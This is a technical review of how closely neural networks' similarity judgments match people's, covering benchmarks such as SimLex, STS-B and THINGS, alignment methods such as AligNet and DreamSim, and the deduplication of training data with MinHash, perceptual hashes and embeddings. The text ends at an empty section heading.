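Testing models on items where their predictions disagree can reveal differences that random items miss. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same design but different training. In all, 864 people ranked pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces looked. On random pairs of faces seen from the front, the six networks predicted these rankings about equally well. Guo and colleagues then generated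 pairs for which the networks' predictions differed as much as possible. On these pairs, two of the networks trained on synthetic faces did clearly worse than the other four.

The chosen pairs also widened the gap between the best networks and the human ceiling, and none of the six networks reached that ceiling. Agreement with people on random items may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the items that are hardest to judge. The best network depended on the kind of face. A network trained to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind an image was among the best on the simpler synthetic faces, while one trained to identify people in real photographs did best on realistic ones.

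### From similarity to a shared name

These tests measure which things are more alike, but not the threshold at which things are alike enough to count as the same. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, comes closer to measuring that threshold by reanalysing experiments in which 520 adults learned made-up words. Participants saw one or three photographs of things a word named, then looked through 24 more photographs and picked everything else the word could name.

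People were less likely to extend the word to photographs whose embeddings were further from the average embedding of the examples. This held for each of eight trained networks and for an untrained network with random weights, so some agreement with people requires no training. The relationship was stronger in the untrained network than in two of the trained ones.

The examples also changed how broadly people applied a word. After seeing three Dalmatians, people rarely applied it to other kinds of animal, but after seeing three different animals, they usually did. Across all the words, they extended the name to 1.1% of such distant relatives after narrow examples and 77.5% after varied ones, a difference of 76.4 percentage points. Vera found that no fixed threshold on any trained network's distances fully reproduced this difference. The best produced a difference of 66.7 points, or about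 one photograph too few out of twelve. That shortfall is small, but two artificial learners that accepted the same number of photographs could still accept different ones.

### Ratings of words and sentences

Researchers test text embeddings by comparing a model's cosine similarities with human similarity ratings, usually by correlation. SimLex-999 contains ratings for 999 pairs of words. It separates similarity from association, so "clothes" and "closet" should get a low rating even though they often occur together. The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, or STS-B, contains ratings for pairs of sentences, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent in meaning.

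Li and colleagues object that these datasets rate each pair in isolation, which makes it hard to see how a model orders one pair relative to another. A single rating also doesn't show in what respect two sentences are similar. "She flew to Paris on Monday" and "He drove to Paris on Monday" match if the question is where someone went, but not if it is how they travelled. Comparing a fixed cosine similarity with a fixed threshold gives the same answer to both questions. Some current embedding models, such as multilingual-e5-large-instruct, accept a written instruction with the text, so a user can at least state the question.

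Negation and numbers cause a related problem, because a small change in wording can reverse or greatly alter the meaning. The simplest text embedding, which just counts words, shows how this happens:

| Compared with "The drug lowers blood pressure" | Shared words | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug never lowers blood pressure" | 5 | 5/√30 ≈ 0.91 |
| "This medicine reduces hypertension" | 0 | 0 |

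With a threshold of 0.7, the method wrongly matches the contradiction and misses the paraphrase. It also gives "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" a similarity of 0.75, although the second dose is ten times the first.

Modern embedding models take account of context and can recognise a paraphrase with no words in common. Whether they also place contradictory sentences far apart depends on their training pairs, as it does for images. It makes sense for a search model to place both sentences about the drug close together, since someone looking up the drug's effects would want to find both, but the same closeness would be an error in a system that removes repeated claims.

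A high score on STS-B does not rule out such errors. If only a few pairs in a dataset differ by a negation or a number, a model can get all of them wrong with little effect on the correlation.

### How language models group words

Categories offer another way to compare people and language models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combines data from three psychology studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, furniture and clothing. People in those studies rated how typical each item was of its category. They considered a robin a very typical bird, for example, and a dress more typical of clothing than a bandage.

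Shani and colleagues took embeddings of these words from more than 40 language models and used an algorithm to sort them into as many groups as people used. They compared the groups by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. Every model did better than chance, with an average of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, came close to recent models. Model size therefore made little difference here, much as it did for the vision networks in the odd-one-out test.

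Agreement was much weaker within the categories. For most models, the correlation between their similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. A model can thus group robins and penguins with other birds without reproducing people's judgment that a robin is a better example of a bird.

The typicality result comes from the models' input layers, which represent each word without context. It is weaker evidence about the embedding models used in search, which combine a whole text into one vector. The study also required access to each model's embeddings, so it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

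Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress information more efficiently while people keep more nuance. They score a set of groups by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

The first term measures how much can be learned from a group's name about which item it contains, the second measures how spread out the groups are, and β sets the balance between them. A lower score means more efficient compression, and the models' groups scored lower than people's.

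This comparison probably favours the models, because the distances come from the models' embeddings and the sorting algorithm looks for groups with small distances. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. The algorithm groups the first two and the last two, and the average squared distance from each group's mean is 0.25. If people group the first with the third and the second with the fourth, the average is 4. The first term is the same for both groupings, so people look less efficient. But people may place the items differently, and their groups could be just as compact in their own space. The result shows that human categories fit the models' distances badly, but not that people compress less.

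### The Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark from 115 people's choices between pairs and used it to test 12 widely used embedding models. Seven handle only text, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's gemini-embedding-001. The other five, versions of CLIP and SigLIP, are multimodal, meaning they handle both text and images.

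The text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons, with text-embedding-3-large the highest. The multimodal models averaged only 52% to 57%, when guessing would give 50%. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the text models faced only words while the multimodal ones also faced images and mixtures:

| What people compared | Different comparisons | Human answers | Agreement of multimodal models |
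|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of words | 100 | 919 | Lowest, below 50% for some models |
| Pairs of images | 100 | 1,039 | 58.5% to 63.5% |
| Pairs of an image and a word | 672 | 917 | 51.5% to 56.1% |

On words alone, the multimodal models scored even lower than their averages, so the text models' advantage there seems real. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to match images with text may leave a model less able to make fine distinctions between words. However, with 100 comparisons, chance alone could move a score about nine points in either direction, so the 69% is compatible with a true score between about 60% and 78%.

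Li and colleagues interpret the scores as partial alignment between models and people. But people agreed on only 52.8% of the 161 comparisons that received exactly two answers. Almost all of these must have paired images with words, because comparisons of words alone received about nine answers each and comparisons of images alone about ten. The 52.8% figure is therefore relevant to the multimodal models' scores on mixed pairs, but has little bearing on the text models' scores.

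For the mixed pairs, the agreement of 0.528 between people suggests a very low ceiling on model accuracy. If a share p of people prefers the more popular option, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.528 when p is about 0.62. A perfect model could therefore match about 62% of individual answers if every comparison had the same split, but only 53% if people were unanimous on a few comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The multimodal models matched 51.5% to 56.1%, which is within or just below that range. Most of the mixed comparisons had only one answer, so the models were mostly scored against individual answers.

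Because there were only 161 comparisons, the true rate of agreement between two people could be as high as 60%, which would allow a ceiling of up to about 72%. The models may have more room for improvement than the first calculation suggests, but much of the gap between their scores and 100% probably comes from people disagreeing with each other.

For words, how well a model appears to match people depends on how agreement is scored. Li and colleagues define agreement as matching a participant's own choice, but their breakdown by type of comparison uses the majority's choice. A score of 69% would be close to the ceiling for matching individuals, which is about 72% on the comparisons with the most answers, but well below the ceiling for matching the majority.

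Some of the disagreement may also come from consistent differences between people, which a model could learn. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers started with DreamSim, a model trained on human similarity judgments, and gave each person a separate set of weights for the 1,792 numbers in its embeddings. They then used the general and personal versions of DreamSim to adjust models that predict each person's brain activity.

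The personal versions brought these models closest to each person's own judgments. They also reproduced which people judged similarity alike, while the general version did not. The sample was only eight people, but the result suggests that a model could match the majority perfectly and still be wrong about particular people in predictable ways.

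## Training models to judge similarity as people do

Comparing trained networks shows which ones agree with people but seldom shows why, because the networks usually differ in several ways at once. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of a network's training, then checking whether its similarity judgments move closer to people's and whether its other abilities improve or get worse.

### Metrics fitted to human choices

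An early method left the network alone and changed only how much each of its features counted. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) computed the similarity of images i and j as

s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i. The weights wₖ are those that best reproduce people's similarity judgments, so they resemble Nosofsky's attention weights applied to features that a network has learned from photographs.

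LPIPS, a measure of image similarity from 2018, also relies on network features and human choices. People saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted copies, for instance one blurred and one with altered colours, and chose the copy closer to the original. Because people sometimes disagreed, a model could match at most about 83% of their choices. Both copies always came from the same patch, so the choices contain little information about whether two different photographs show similar things.

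Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, used an image generator to fill this gap. Each of their 20,000 triplets has a reference picture and two variations with roughly the same content but a different pose, layout, colour or number of objects. They kept only triplets on which six to ten people all agreed, then adjusted existing networks to match the choices. The loss for a triplet is

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (d_far − d_near))

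where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the reference, and "near" is the variation people chose. If the distances are 0.20 and 0.22, the loss is 0.03, and it reaches zero once the gap is 0.05. According to *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, the resulting metric depends heavily on foreground objects and meaning but also responds to colour and layout.

### Matching people without losing detail

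A network can agree with people more and become less useful. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, fitted a matrix to the THINGS odd-one-out choices in two ways. The naive fit had to match people's choices and keep its entries small. The other, called gLocal, also carried a penalty for changing which ImageNet photographs lay close to one another. The results for one version of CLIP were as follows:

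| Embeddings | Agreement with people on THINGS | Accuracy from five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% |
| Naive fit | 60.13% | 47.62% |
| gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% |

The two fits agree with people almost equally often, but the naive fit lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points. Objects drawn at random from THINGS are seldom two breeds of dog, so a matrix that erased the difference between a beagle and a poodle would still match nearly all of people's choices. After the naive fit, only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs had the same nearest neighbour as before, compared with 76.3% after the gLocal fit.

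The naive fit did make the same network better at detecting images that did not belong to a given category, a task for which broad categories may be enough, but gLocal improved this more. gLocal helped networks trained on ImageNet labels much less than networks trained on captions.

To check that the human choices mattered, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each one with a different answer. Training on these wrong answers either left the embeddings unchanged or made them substantially worse at later tasks.

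### AligNet

gLocal adjusts a finished network with one matrix. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a similar matrix to generate training data for whole networks. Their method, AligNet, has four steps:

1. The researchers start with a large version of SigLIP and fit a map x′ = Wx + b to the THINGS choices. A penalty keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves most nearest neighbours in place. The adjusted network is the *teacher*.
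2. The teacher embeds the ImageNet training photographs, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into broad groups.
3. A program draws two photographs from one group and a third from another, and records the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible odd one out. It can label millions of triplets this way without asking anyone.
4. Another network, the *student*, trains to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its original parameters.

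The student's loss for each triplet is

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a loss of about 0.13, while one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of about 0.36. Both students pick the same odd one out as the teacher, but the second is far too confident. The teacher's probabilities came from a similar step, in which the researchers fitted it to estimates of how divided people would be instead of to single answers. It matched 61.7% of the choices on the THINGS test, where the researchers put the ceiling at 66.7%.

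Most comparisons in THINGS are between unrelated objects, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people. Their dataset, Levels, has three kinds of triplet. Some contain objects from broadly different categories, some contain subtly different objects from one category, and some test where one category ends and another begins. An average over all three could hide a failure on one. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this is a general problem with alignment scores.

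| Kind of triplet | Networks before AligNet | Networks after AligNet | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Subtle differences within a category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gains are largest for broad categories, which are also mostly what the networks learn from the training triplets. For subtle differences, AligNet raised the weaker networks' scores but not the best score. DINOv1, a network that learned without labels, is listed at 62.9% both before and after AligNet.

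Some networks score higher than people here. The researchers scored each network against the majority's answer, and the last column shows how often one person matches the majority of the others. A network that always gives the most popular answer can exceed that rate, so the rate is not a human ceiling in the sense used earlier. A higher score therefore does not mean that a network is more humanlike than a person.

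The networks also became unsure about the triplets that people found hard. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards. On Levels, two general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks did before AligNet training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the networks did after it.

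AligNet training generally moved photographs from the same everyday category closer together in the model's embeddings, and those from different broad categories further apart. For example, a standard vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which share their colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed them near other animals.

This reorganisation helped with several other tasks. When networks had one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and for one network it rose 2.7-fold on a dataset of pets. All the networks improved on BREEDS, which tests whether a network that has learned a broad category from some of its members recognises others. For example, a network that learned "dog" from terriers might be tested on poodles. The networks also improved by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural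 photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

### Weights that depend on the context

AligNet still gives every pair of photographs one similarity, whatever else is in view. Born and colleagues added context to both ordinary networks and their AligNet versions. In their task the context is the photograph at the centre of the grid, such as the deer. They first apply a learned matrix to each embedding and set its length to 1, then compute

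s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ, with A_c = B_cᵀ B_c

A single layer turns the embedding of the context photograph c into the matrix B_c. If A_c is the identity matrix, the result is ordinary cosine similarity. A penalty during training keeps A_c close to the identity.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the similarity is 0.6 for the dog and the cart, 0.8 for the canoe and the cart, and 0 for the dog and the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer makes the first number count four times as much, the similarity of the dog and the cart rises to 2.4, and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

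Adding context raised agreement with people by up to 15% over a version with only the fixed matrix. It helped all three kinds of network tested, with and without AligNet. The method is practical for search because the system stores one embedding per photograph and needs only one extra matrix multiplication for each new context.

Part of the gain may have a simpler source. The odd one out in each triplet is always a photograph that the participant had passed over, so it seemed less like the context than the other two. If B_c is just the context's own embedding, the formula becomes

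s(i, j | c) = (c · xᵢ)(c · xⱼ)

If the similarities to the deer are 0.8 for the dog, 0.5 for the cart and 0.1 for the canoe, the products are 0.40 for the dog and cart, 0.08 for the dog and canoe, and 0.05 for the cart and canoe, so the dog and cart are the closest pair. A model could therefore do well by finding the photograph least like the deer, without learning which features a deer makes important. A model that is never shown the deer cannot use this rule.

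The weights can also stretch the embedding space in any direction, while people seem able to attend only to certain dimensions. Because s(i, j | c) equals s(j, i | c), the method cannot reproduce the asymmetries Tversky found.

### Changes that use no similarity labels

Networks can also move closer to people without training on anyone's similarity judgments. Lu and colleagues changed the order in which a network sees detail. A newborn's sight is blurred, low in contrast and almost without colour, and it takes years to mature. The researchers combined measurements of sight from birth to age 25 into a schedule that alters the training photographs. In one version each pass through the data stands for two months of life. The program alters each photograph in three ways:

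- It blurs the photograph as much as the visual acuity at that age requires.
- It splits the photograph into waves of different widths and deletes those too faint for someone of that age to see.
- It mixes the colour photograph with a grey copy, I = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour, where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

The version tuned for accuracy raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 34% to 70% and its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Versions tuned more strongly for shape reached shape biases of 83% and 90%, but the one at 83% lost about four points of accuracy. Lu and colleagues chose these versions after comparing many settings by shape bias and accuracy, so a separate test is better evidence. On the scenes with hidden shapes, the version tuned most strongly for shape identified 36%, compared with 9% for the standard ResNet-50. The version tuned for accuracy identified only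 16%, about the same as CLIP.

The network followed shape less often when the researchers shuffled the ages, so that it was trained on the same kinds of alteration in random order. Contrast had a larger effect than blur, which earlier studies had emphasised. A network trained with only the contrast schedule had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for only the blur schedule and 85% for all three alterations together.

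These tests measure what a network recognises, so they are only indirect evidence about similarity. But Lu and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of the hidden-shape scenes. Networks trained on their schedule grouped the scenes by hidden shape, while the others they plotted, including CLIP, grouped them mostly by background. A search for similar pictures would probably return different results with the two kinds of network.

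*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* changed the objective and kept the design and the data fixed. A discriminative network learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x), and a generative one learns how probable the image itself is, p(x). The researchers used a network that can do both, since

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

They trained 11 versions that gave the generative part a weight α from 0 to 1 and the discriminative part the rest, after rescaling the two parts to have comparable influence. In all six comparisons with people, a mixture of the two matched best. The best α was about 0.3 for using the parts of an image that people find informative, and about 0.8 for reproducing how people's labels vary on ambiguous pictures. It was about 0.6 on the LPIPS data, the only one of the six tests that directly measures people's similarity judgments.

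Several of the tests require the network to name objects, which a purely generative network never learned to do, so its poor results on them are unsurprising. The similarity test and a test of how glossy surfaces look are more informative. In the gloss test, the best mixture was about half and half. Some earlier findings in favour of generative models also have a simpler explanation. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), removing fine detail from the images given to a discriminative model reproduces part of the generative models' advantage.

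A network trained only to reconstruct images can learn to judge distortions somewhat as people do. *From Images to Perception* (2025) reports this result for a small network modelled on early human vision and trained without human labels. Moderate amounts of noise and blur increased the network's agreement with people, but larger amounts reduced it.

### Does agreement with people make networks better?

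Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect benefits at both extremes of agreement. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object through answers such as "it is closer to the cat than to the car". If the student's own similarities would reverse an answer with probability ε, the teacher is in effect speaking over a noisy line, and each answer carries at most

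C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. The student then needs about 1/C answers for every one it would need on a perfect line:

| Share of answers reversed | Usable information per answer | Answers needed for each useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a U-shaped curve, in which networks learn slowest when their similarity judgments agree moderately with people's and faster when agreement is high or low. They reasoned that a student who gets 90% of the answers backwards can learn as fast as one who gets 10% backwards, provided the student knows to reverse them. They found the predicted curve when they compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human judgments. On ImageNet-A, by one measure of agreement, the five networks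 that agreed most with people averaged 59.9% accuracy, the five in the middle averaged 10.3%, and the five that agreed least averaged 30.9%.

The theory explains the upper end of this curve better than the lower end. A network whose similarity judgments were unrelated to people's would reverse about half the answers, and is unlikely to reverse 90% of them by chance. The networks at the lower end may share some other advantage. All the versions of one design, BEiT, agreed very little with people and still learned well from few examples.

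Other causes could also explain the upper end. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for accuracy on ImageNet, but they observed that first training models on a larger version of ImageNet seemed to raise both agreement with people and learning from few examples. Agreement accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per class. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged.

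In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether matching human similarity judgments improves networks on other tasks. They adjusted several networks to match the DreamSim choices and compared each with its original. On counting objects, the adjusted networks made smaller errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. They were also better at finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot. CLIP's first result, for example, was correct 8.6% of the time after the adjustment, up from 4.6%. Most results for estimating depth and outlining objects also improved, but results for standard image classification did not.

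The improvement depended on which human judgments the researchers used. They repeated the training with 13,900 triplets from each of four sources and tested counting and garment search:

| Source of the triplets | What the triplets teach | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Pose, layout, colour, number of objects | Largest improvement |
| LPIPS | Blur, colour shifts and other distortions | Little change |
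| THINGS | Which kinds of object belong together | Worse |
| ImageNet labels | Which photographs share a class | Little change |

Sundaram and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to the number of objects when they compare DreamSim pictures, so networks fitted to those choices learn to represent it. In the THINGS task, a person who picks the odd one out of an aeroplane, an elephant and a football has no reason to count. AligNet also began with THINGS and improved other abilities, but it had penalties to preserve existing detail. Its main tests were of classification, so they do not show whether it would help or harm counting.

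Changes that usually raise a network's classification accuracy can reduce its agreement with people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger alterations of the training images all tended to reduce agreement with people's judgments of distorted images. Agreement may still make a network easier to understand. Among the six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), those that matched people's broad similarity judgments had features that people found easier to interpret, while accuracy on other tasks was unrelated to how easy the features were to interpret. Six models are too few to establish the cause.

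### Learning which actions people approve of

Similarity also affects how a system generalises from feedback about its behaviour. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that is penalised for taking candy. The robot should then avoid other kinds of theft without having to try each one.

In the simplest version of their model, with one rated action, the predicted score of a new action is its similarity to the rated one multiplied by that action's score. Suppose stealing candy scores −2, and compare a human-like measure of similarity with one that mainly counts shared words:

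| New action | Human-like similarity | Predicted score | Word-based similarity | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a bicycle | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Buy candy | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

With the word-based measure, the robot would avoid the shop and might still take the bicycle.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were. The researchers also took similarities from 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT, and gave each set to a simple learning program. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten available actions and received that action's morality rating with noise added. It practised on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

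Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings and chose fewer actions that people scored below 50, both during practice and on the new actions. The results were similar for ten judgments, including fairness and honesty. The exception was difficulty. More human-like similarities had no significant effect on new actions there, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Human-like similarities were also not the best choice when the reward was just the length of the description, so they help with particular tasks and not with learning in general.

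The study has two limitations. The 20 sets of similarities came from models that differ in much more than their agreement with people. Wynn and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they corrupted the similarities directly, and the program made more bad choices. But they had computed the uncorrupted similarities from the morality scores, so corrupting them also removed information about the right answers. A more useful result of the simulation is that, below a certain level of agreement, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity, so a poor measure of similarity can be more harmful than none.

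### Whose judgments, and for what purpose

Every set of labels comes from particular people doing a particular task. Wynn and colleagues recruited English-speaking internet users in the United States. Fu and colleagues discarded every triplet on which people disagreed, so their labels leave out the doubtful cases. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used averaged judgments, which they acknowledge may not represent any individual. If half the participants sort objects by colour and the other half by use, a model fitted to the average gives some weight to both colour and use and matches neither group.

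Fitting many networks to the same labels also makes them more alike. Avitan and Golan found that the similarity tables of different vision networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting to THINGS and much more strongly afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues saw the same convergence with AligNet and attributed it to the student networks learning the human hierarchy of categories. That is probably right, but the students all learned from one teacher, so they could also share its mistakes. Several such networks used to check one another would then catch fewer mistakes than if their mistakes were independent.

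For some tasks, human similarity judgments are the wrong target. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where physical laws matter and human intuitions may not help. The AligNet researchers warn that people's judgments contain errors and contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

The purpose matters for ordinary photographs too. AligNet tends to move photographs of the same everyday category closer together, which helps a network recognise a new breed of dog as a dog. But a system that looks for copies of one photograph needs to keep different dogs apart. If its engineers switched to the adjusted embeddings without changing the similarity threshold, the system would probably mistake more photographs of different dogs for copies.

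## Removing duplicates from training and test data

Training data for large models contains so many copies that developers have to find them automatically. Each method defines a copy differently, and none of the definitions quite matches what people would call the same.

One reason to remove copies is that models memorise them. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Language models trained on such collections copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Removing duplicates made this copying about ten times rarer, and the models needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

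Copies also waste computing power. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained small language models on data in which 90% of the text appeared once and the other 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. A moderate number of repeats did the most damage. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at roughly 100 to 150 repeats, where it only matched a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computing power. The 67% depends on a curve fitted to six training runs, so the effect on a much larger model is uncertain.

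If the training data contains copies of test questions, a model can answer them by recalling that data. Lee and colleagues found such overlap in over 4% of the items set aside for checking models in standard datasets. Developers call the removal of test items from training data *decontamination*.

No method catches every copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) attributes this partly to "duplicate" having several valid definitions. The definition may even depend on the model. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), two documents with the same meaning but different wording affect a capable model's training much as exact copies do.

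### Matching words

The standard method for text compares *n-grams*, which are overlapping runs of n words or word pieces. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two documents, their overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "The sales tax in Ohio is 5.75 percent" and "The sales tax in Iowa is 6 percent" each have six runs of three words. Together they have ten different runs, two of which appear in both, so the overlap is 0.2.

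Computing this for every pair of documents in a large collection would take far too long. *MinHash* estimates it from a short summary of each document:

1. A hash function turns every n-gram into a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document.
2. The program repeats this with other hash functions, for example 128 in total, which gives each document a list of 128 numbers.
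3. The share of positions at which two lists agree is an estimate of the overlap.

This works because the smallest number is equally likely to come from any n-gram in the two documents combined. The documents agree at that position only if the smallest number came from an n-gram they share.

To avoid comparing every pair of lists, the program can cut each list into, say, 16 bands of eight numbers and compare two documents only if at least one band matches completely. For two documents with overlap J, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is about 95% when J is 0.8 and 6% when J is 0.5.

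MinHash is still commonly used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using it for all the model's pretraining data and accepting some false matches in exchange for speed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *CuraWeb* to cut 23.3 billion web pages to 8.0 billion.

Many of the remaining pages followed a template, such as tax calculators for different places or salary calculators for different states, and some groups contained hundreds of thousands of pages. MinHash had missed them because changing the details changes many of the n-grams. Li, Zhou and colleagues treat these pages as equivalent in meaning, but someone who wanted Iowa's tax rate could not use a page that gave Ohio's. The researchers may be right that another page from the same template adds little to training, though it does add one fact.

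### Hashing images

A *perceptual hash* is a short code for an image that should stay nearly constant under small visual changes. Platforms also use such codes to recognise known illegal images. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used a common version to help reduce 2.9 billion image-text pairs to 103.8 million:

1. The program converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
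2. It rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that describe the overall layout of light and dark to narrow ones that describe fine detail.
3. It keeps the strengths of the 64 broadest waves, an 8 × 8 block.
4. It writes 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others, which gives a 64-bit code.

The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ between their codes. Resizing or mild compression mainly affects fine detail, so it changes few bits. Aubin and colleagues found copies with different compression at a distance of 2, and copies with slightly different resolution or colour at 4. A program that only counts images with identical codes as duplicates would miss these copies.

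Unrelated images can also have nearly identical codes. Aubin and colleagues found matches at a distance of 1 among images of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background. A shoe matched an SD card because both were centred on a white background.

These matches occur because the hash keeps an image's layout and discards most of what people use to tell a shoe from an SD card. Chance does not explain them, since if codes were spread evenly over all the possibilities, 121 million images, about the number in the merged collection, would contain on average well under one pair at a distance of 1 or less. Allowing a larger distance adds more matches, because a 64-bit code has 64 neighbours that differ in one bit but 635,376 that differ in four.

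The same hash misses copies that people would recognise at once. Mirroring a photograph or cropping it heavily moves the light and dark areas, so the copy's code can differ from the original's as much as an unrelated picture's would. In *VL-Dedup*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a perceptual hashing tool on images that they had cropped, rotated, recoloured and watermarked, and half of which they had also mirrored. The tool had found every matching pair before the edits, but it missed 4,975 of 8,701 afterwards.

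Aubin and colleagues therefore added a second step using SSCD, a network trained to recognise edited copies. They treated two images as copies if the cosine similarity of their SSCD embeddings was at least 0.75, which removed another 5.2 million images. This caught mirrored and cropped copies but introduced a new kind of false match. Two bar charts made from the same template had a similarity of 0.92 although they showed completely different data, and two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations had a similarity of 0.91.

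The perceptual hash did better on the charts, whose hashes differed by 20 bits. The hashes of the quotations differed by only 4 bits, so, like the other method, it missed the words that a person would read first. Aubin and colleagues consider it harmful to remove such pictures, because an image generator needs them to learn to draw text.

### Comparing embeddings

*SemDeDup*, a method from 2023, uses embeddings to find items with similar content even if their words or pixels differ. It has four steps:

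1. A trained network turns every item into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups of nearby points.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of each pair within a group and marks the pair as duplicates if the similarity reaches a threshold.
4. It keeps one item from each set of duplicates.

Clustering a million items into 10,000 equal groups reduces the number of comparisons from 500 billion to about 50 million. However, the program never compares copies that fall into different groups, so it misses those duplicates. The *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using this approach on videos, with 10,000 groups, and keeping the copy with the highest resolution. This removed about 30% of the training data.

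A threshold that works for one kind of data may fail for another. *SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent set thresholds for four collections of images after examining samples of each. All four used the same type of embedding, but the thresholds were 0.85 for web pages, 0.90 for science and engineering pages, and 0.93 for both tables and scenes containing text.

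The sample used to set the threshold matters too. Liu and colleagues set SemDeDup's threshold at 0.995 using unedited copies, which have almost identical embeddings. At that threshold, its F1 score, which equals 1 only when there are no false or missed matches, was 1 on unedited copies but 0.16 on the most heavily edited ones.

### False matches at high similarity

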